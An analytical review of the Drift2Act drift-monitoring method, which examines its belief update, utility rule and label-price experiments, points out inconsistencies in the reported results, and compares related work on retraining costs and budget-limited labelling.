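At each step, Drift2Act compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 inputs from a normal period and computes five signals. Two measure how far the inputs have moved, one using a statistical distance and the other using how well a small classifier can tell recent inputs from older ones. The other three are the change in the entropy of the deployed classifier's answers, the change in its calibration error on any labels that have arrived, and the largest shift within any one group of inputs.

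A logistic regression trained on simulated drift turns these signals into probabilities for four states: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and subgroup drift. Drift2Act combines these with its previous belief:

$$b_t(d) \propto q(d \mid z_t)\sum_{d'} T_{d'd}\, b_{t-1}(d')$$

q(d | z_t) is the probability the regression assigns to state d after seeing the signals z_t, and T_{d'd} is the chance that state d' turns into state d in one step. Suppose the sum on the right is 70% for no drift and 10% for each type of drift, and the regression assigns 10% to no drift, 60% to covariate drift, 20% to concept drift and 10% to subgroup drift. Multiplying and rescaling gives a new belief of about 44% for no drift, 37.5% for covariate drift, 12.5% for concept drift and 6% for subgroup drift.

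Drift2Act then looks at the certificate. If the bound on risk is above 20%, the classifier abstains, and Drift2Act schedules a rollback, or a retraining if it has rolled back too recently. The belief and the price of labels play no part in this decision. If the bound is at most 20%, Drift2Act chooses between doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting and auditing, and takes the action with the highest utility:

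$$U(a) = \sum_d b_t(d)\,G(d,a) - \lambda\, c(a)$$

G(d, a) is the expected gain from action a in state d, c(a) is the cost of the action, and λ is how much gain the operator would give up to save one unit of cost. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for actions likely to leave the certificate above the threshold. That penalty is always zero in this branch, because the certificate is already below the threshold and Drift2Act never predicts that an action will raise it.

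Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the gains in advance from 200 simulated drift episodes per dataset. A gain of 1 means the error rate 150 steps later is expected to be ten percentage points lower than if the operator had done nothing.

| | Recalibrate | Adapt | Audit | Retrain | Roll back | Fall back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Covariate drift | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
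| Concept drift | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Subgroup drift | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 per label | 12.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Some of these gains are puzzling. The table lists a 7.5-point fall in the error rate for an audit under concept drift, although an audit does not change the model. The fall presumably comes from later actions that use the labels. The table also lists the same gain for an audit with 8 labels as for one with 64.

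### What Drift2Act achieved

The Camelyon17 stream contains data from several hospitals in turn, then returns to one that the classifier has already seen. Another stream uses DomainNet, a set of object pictures in styles such as sketches and clip art, and a third applies all three types of simulated drift to small photographs. The table shows the main comparison on Camelyon17. Needless interventions are those made while the risk was already below the threshold, and they are given as a share of all steps.

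| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery (steps) | Worst-group accuracy | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only raise alarms | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 0.71 | 5% |
| Only abstain when unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Retrain every 1,200 steps | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 0.77 | 21% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 0.79 | 82% |
| Drift2Act without certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 0.78 | 16% |
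| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 0.81 | 10% |

Drift2Act had the fewest violations and the fastest recovery, at less than half the cost of constant adaptation. It had one violation on DomainNet and none on the photographs. The researchers also removed one part of the program at a time. When a single drift score replaced the belief about drift types, Drift2Act had four violations on Camelyon17 and took 90 steps to recover. When it bought labels at a fixed rate instead of in response to its signals, it had two violations and took 76 steps, at almost the same total cost.

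The recovery times conflict with the paper's definitions. The system that only raises alarms takes 210 steps to bring its risk back to the threshold, so it should have at least 210 violations, but it has 46. Drift2Act has no violations, so its recovery time should be zero. The experiments must have measured at least one of these quantities differently.

These results have also had only light scrutiny. The paper's authors are listed on the schedule of *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The workshop's call for papers specified double-blind review but allowed work in progress and described submissions as non-archival. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) compares Drift2Act with Ginart and colleagues' MLDEMON only as related work, without a new test.

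### The price test

Lamaakal and colleagues ran Drift2Act on the Camelyon17 stream with labels priced at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 units. They say the low price represents light human checking and the high price represents expert review. In separate tests, they changed the label budget and the delay before labels arrive. Each row of the table changes one setting from the standard run, which has a price of 0.05, a budget of 3,000 labels and a delay of 50 steps.

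| Setting | Total cost | Violations | Recovery (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Price 0.01 | 23.5 | 0 | 58 |
| Price 0.10 | 25.2 | 1 | 70 |
| Budget 1,000 | 21.4 | 2 | 86 |
| Budget 2,000 | 23.0 | 1 | 72 |
| Budget 5,000 | 26.8 | 0 | 55 |
| No delay | 23.1 | 0 | 54 |
| Delay 100 | 26.2 | 1 | 78 |

Raising the price of a label tenfold increased the total cost by 1.7 units and lengthened recovery by 12 steps. Worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.80, and needless interventions rose from 11% to 12%. The single violation at the highest price has a spread of 1, so it may be due to chance.

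The slower recovery is more likely to be real. The paper gives recovery times of 58 ± 5 steps at the lowest price and 70 ± 6 at the highest. The simulated episodes used five random seeds. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, one per seed, the difference is about 3.4 standard errors. If they are standard errors, it is only about 1.5.

The most expensive labels slowed recovery about as much as cutting the budget from 3,000 labels to 2,000. Doubling the delay added 16 steps to recovery, compared with eight for doubling the price. An operator who replaces quick checkers with busy specialists may face both changes at once. The timing of purchases seems to matter as much as their price, since recovery took 76 steps when labels were bought at a fixed rate at the standard price and 70 when purchases were well timed at twice that price.

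### When an audit loses to a cheaper action

The gain table shows how the price could produce this effect. When the signals are strong, Drift2Act requests 32 labels, so an audit costs 0.32, 1.6 or 3.2 units at the three prices. The paper does not appear to give a value for λ. Suppose it is 0.2, so that one unit of cost cancels out two percentage points of improvement. If Drift2Act is certain that concept drift has occurred, the utilities at a label price of c are

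$$\begin{aligned}
U(\text{recalibrate}) &= 0.20 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.16\\
U(\text{adapt}) &= 0.30 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.10\\
U(\text{audit}) &= 0.75 - 0.2 \times 32c = 0.75 - 6.4c
\end{aligned}$$

The audit has the highest utility until the price c reaches about 0.092, where 6.4c equals 0.59. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs, and its last row uses the mixed belief from the earlier example.

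| Belief | Audit at 0.01 | Audit at 0.05 | Audit at 0.10 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.56 | Recalibrate, 0.06 |
| Covariate drift | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.39 | Adapt, 0.50 |
| Concept drift | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.11 | Recalibrate, 0.16 |
| Subgroup drift | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.21 | Recalibrate, 0.21 |
| Mixed | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.36 | Recalibrate, 0.18 |

Under covariate drift, Drift2Act would choose adaptation even if labels were free, so their price doesn't affect the choice. Under concept and subgroup drift, audits have by far the largest gains of the four actions, but a high price can rule them out. At a price of 0.10, Drift2Act would respond to concept drift by recalibrating, which is predicted to lower the error rate by 2 points, instead of auditing, which is predicted to lower it by 7.5.

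Uncertainty greatly lowers the label price at which recalibration overtakes the audit, to 0.016 with the mixed belief. Drift2Act's belief is likely to be mixed like this soon after a change, before its signals have settled.

Drift2Act predicts the same gain from an audit whether it uses 8 labels or 32. Stronger evidence of drift makes it request the larger audit, which costs four times as much, so it is, oddly, more likely to reject an audit when the evidence is strong. With 8 labels instead of 32, auditing would remain the preferred action under concept drift up to a label price of about 0.37, well beyond the tested range.

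These switching prices depend heavily on the assumed weight, as the next table shows for 32 labels.

| λ | Switching price, concept drift | Switching price, subgroup drift | Choice under covariate drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.188 | Adapt |
| 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.100 | Adapt |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.044 | Recalibrate |
| 1.0 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Recalibrate |

The published results suggest that the weight λ is at least 0.5. When there is no drift, recalibrating has a utility of 0.10 − 0.2λ and doing nothing has a utility of zero. If λ were below 0.5, Drift2Act would recalibrate at every step of a stable stream, but it intervened needlessly in only about 10% of steps.

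With a weight of 0.5 or more, a 32-label audit becomes a worse choice than recalibration before the label price reaches the standard 0.05, so the main change in behaviour should come between 0.01 and 0.05. Recovery slowed by four steps in that range and by eight between 0.05 and 0.10, but the spread of five or six steps is too large to show where the change happened.

### Does the experiment show the shift?

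Lamaakal and colleagues explain the price test by writing that when labels are cheap, Drift2Act audits more, gets a tighter bound and leaves fallback sooner. When labels are expensive, they say, it relies more on recalibration and adaptation and stays in fallback longer to limit spending on labels, while safety remains strong.

The price test results don't include how often Drift2Act took each action, so we can't check whether it audited less when labels cost more. The utility formula makes this plausible, but Drift2Act also buys labels for the certificate at every step, before it chooses an action. The rule for how many labels to buy uses the drift signals and the previous certificate, and has no term for price. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* likewise describes Drift2Act as using drift evidence to set the size of the audit.

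If the certificate uses the same number of labels at every price, expensive labels do not widen its bound. Extra labels from audits that Drift2Act chooses by utility could still tighten it, but it is unclear whether those labels would enter the certificate's sample, because the pseudocode gives instructions for carrying out every intervention except an audit. The researchers also do not report the bound's width at each price.

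The claim about fallback fits the published rule even less well. Drift2Act requests 64 labels, its largest audit, whenever the certificate is above the threshold, so it buys labels fastest during fallback, whatever they cost. As explained earlier, 64 labels are too few for this bound to certify a risk of 20%, so the experiments probably used some other rule. Recovery may also have slowed because Drift2Act chose recalibration over an audit early in a drift. The classifier could then have kept making more errors, and a later certificate would have taken longer to pass.

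Safety should hold at any label price because the gate lets the classifier answer only when Drift2Act has a certificate. With no labels, there would be no certificate, so the classifier would never answer and there would be no violations. The price test is therefore weak evidence that expensive labels are harmless. The harm would appear as lower coverage, which the test does not report.

The test also keeps the 0.3 charge for fallback and the accuracy of the labels fixed, though both would probably change with the price of a label in practice. The results at 0.01 are for expert-quality labels at a low price, so they do not show whether light checking is good enough.

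### Which labels count towards the cost?

The price may not apply to most of the labels. At 0.05 units each, 3,000 labels would cost 150 units, six times the total cost of the standard run. Drift2Act may have bought far fewer labels than its budget allowed, but then raising the limit from 3,000 to 5,000 should have had no effect. Instead, it cut recovery from 62 steps to 55.

One explanation is that Drift2Act used the whole budget and the reported total leaves out most of these labels. The paper's cost formula adds up the cost of one chosen action per step, and the certificate's audit is separate from that action. If the total excludes the labels from that audit, the price affects only the audits that Drift2Act chooses by utility. The experiment would then have raised the price of only a small part of the labelling. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues include every audit request in their label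 counts for PORTAL.

Another possibility is that the size of each audit depends on the remaining budget. The pseudocode passes the remaining budget to the function that sets the audit size, although the published rule does not use it. A larger budget could then lead to larger audits even if Drift2Act never came close to the limit.

Other figures suggest that the total does include some certificate labels. The paper reports two versions of Drift2Act without the safety gate, one costing 18.7 units and the other 23.7, and describes them in nearly identical terms. The difference of 5.0 units equals the standard price of 100 labels, so certificate labels could explain the gap if the cheaper version bought none.

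Any such estimate is shaky because the totals do not follow from the listed prices. Adapting at every step cost 58.0 units at 1.0 per adaptation, which implies a stream of 58 steps. Scheduled retraining cost 41.5 units on the same stream, enough for three retrainings 1,200 steps apart, which would need at least 2,400 steps. The adaptation charge may therefore apply once per batch of inputs. The system that only raised alarms also cost 3.2 units, although it took no actions.

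### The case for the authors' explanation

The best support for the paper's explanation comes from the budget test, which directly limited how many labels Drift2Act could buy. Recovery slowed steadily from 55 steps with 5,000 labels to 86 with 1,000. If Drift2Act also buys fewer labels when they are expensive, it should recover more slowly at higher prices, and it did. The results at the highest price closely matched those with the 2,000-label budget, as expected if a high price works like a tighter limit.

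The change in total cost is also consistent with Drift2Act buying fewer labels as the price rose. The total rose by 1.1 units when the price went from 0.01 to 0.05, and by 0.6 units when it went from 0.05 to 0.10. If Drift2Act had taken the same actions at every price, the second increase would have been slightly larger than the first, because the price rose by slightly more. However, both increases are smaller than the spread of about 1.4 units.

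The recovery figures cannot be the time until risk falls below the threshold, so they may instead be the time until the certificate passes and the classifier resumes work. If so, the increase from 58 to 70 steps would itself be evidence of longer fallback. But this reading also has a problem, because with a budget of 1,000 labels, 86 steps of fallback at 0.3 units each would come to 25.8, more than the reported total of 21.4.

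The shift is therefore plausible, but the published figures do not establish it. Drift2Act's pseudocode records the action, the certificate and the number of labels at every step. If the researchers kept these logs, they could count the audits at each price without rerunning the experiment.

### Retraining when labels are part of the cost

Other research on how operating costs should affect an operator's choices mostly considers the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) balances that cost against the performance lost by keeping a model trained on old data. As data arrive, its algorithm, CARA, decides whether to retrain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule also depends on the cost of mistakes and on the model's future performance, which its method forecasts. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny,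 Shisher and colleagues, 2025) studies model updates under concept drift with a limited resource budget.

All of this work treats retraining as a trade-off, and a higher cost should lead an operator to retrain less often. This shift would resemble the one in Drift2Act if new labels made up much of the cost of retraining. In Drift2Act, however, retraining costs 12 units whatever the price of a label. That is the cost of 1,200 labels at the lowest price and 120 at the highest, so retraining becomes cheaper relative to labels as their price rises.

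*What Changed?* counts the labels needed for retraining, at 2,000 each time. On STAGGER, a simulated stream with concept drift, always retraining after an alarm raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%, though this took more than one retraining. On SEA, another such stream, the same policy raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7%. Under covariate drift, 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

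As labels become more expensive, an operator should stop retraining under covariate drift long before stopping on a stream like STAGGER. *What Changed?* did not vary the price of a label, but it found that cutting label purchases barely reduced accuracy under covariate drift and lowered it by 25.8 points on STAGGER. Its method diagnoses the type of drift first and uses no labels for retraining when the drift is covariate.

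The assumed costs of other actions also affect the mix. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) follows a model through nine yearly periods and sets the cost of retraining at 5 and of recalibration at 1. Retraining every year gave the best average AUC, 0.661, at the highest cost, 45. Regular recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it vary more from year to year. In Drift2Act, retraining costs 60 times as much as recalibration, rather than five times, so the same gains would be much less likely to justify retraining.

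### Time as the price of a label

*TIMEGATE* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, measures costs in time. Its method divides a fixed period among labelling, training and evaluation. On Adult, a tabular dataset, extra labelling time improved the model 2.3 times as much as the same amount of extra training time.

This result implies a threshold like the switching prices for Drift2Act. If each label took more than 2.3 times as long and was no more useful, training would become the better use of the next minute. The threshold would change as labels accumulate. In a second experiment, a language model's best accuracy at judging the sentiment of texts rose from 80.3% with 60 labelled texts to 95.5% with 1,200, but 81% of that gain had come by about 240. The experiments did not vary the time per label, and nobody did any labelling during them because the program revealed existing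 labels at a set rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation used for evaluation by testing each new model on 10% of the available test data. They ran a full test at regular intervals and whenever a result was close to the pass mark. In a simulation of 100 rounds, this reduced computation by 57% to 75%, depending on how often the full tests took place. Every model that passed the small test would also have passed the full one, but the simulation drew on earlier runs in which the two tests almost always agreed.

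These savings do not carry over to an audit after drift. The test data already had labels, so a smaller test saved computing time but no labelling. Tests under drift are left to future work, and after drift, old test data may no longer be a reliable guide to current performance.

### When fewer checks miss the drift

Buying fewer labels does little harm if the operator drops the least useful ones. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) identifies internet-connected devices from their network traffic. Its method counts the inputs that look drifted in each period and sets the labelling rate in proportion:

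$$\text{labelling rate} = \frac{\text{drifted inputs in this period}}{\text{highest number in any period so far}} \times \text{maximum rate}$$

When allowed to label at most 0.1% of the traffic, this method labelled 0.083%. It used about a sixth fewer labels than labelling at the full rate, and its F-score was only slightly lower (0.893 compared with 0.897). Like Drift2Act's rule for audit sizes, the formula responds to evidence of drift and has no term for the price of a label.

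*Who Drifted* (2026) shows a much worse result from saving on checks. It monitors a language model with a cheap automated judge and checks some of the answers with a stronger, more expensive one. It varies the base rate of strong checks in 60 runs of 1,200 steps, with a change at step 300. The table gives the cost before the change as a share of the cost of using the strong judge on every answer.

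| Base rate of strong checks | Cost before the change | Runs that never raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.236 | 53% |
| 5% | 0.184 | 82% |
| 2% | 0.154 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.142 | 100% |

Cutting the base rate from 10% to 1% reduced the cost by only 40%, because the cheap judge kept running. At 1%, the monitor missed the change in every run. The change was hard to detect, but a monitor that used the strong judge for everything missed it in only 2% of runs. There were no false alarms at any base rate, so an operator who saw no alarm could easily have assumed that nothing had changed.

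This study also fixed the price of a check, but its results show the risk of buying fewer checks when the price is high. The monitor needs evidence to raise an alarm, so with too few checks the model would keep running after it has changed, making the system less safe. Drift2Act would instead become less useful, because without enough labels it lacks the evidence it needs to let the classifier answer.
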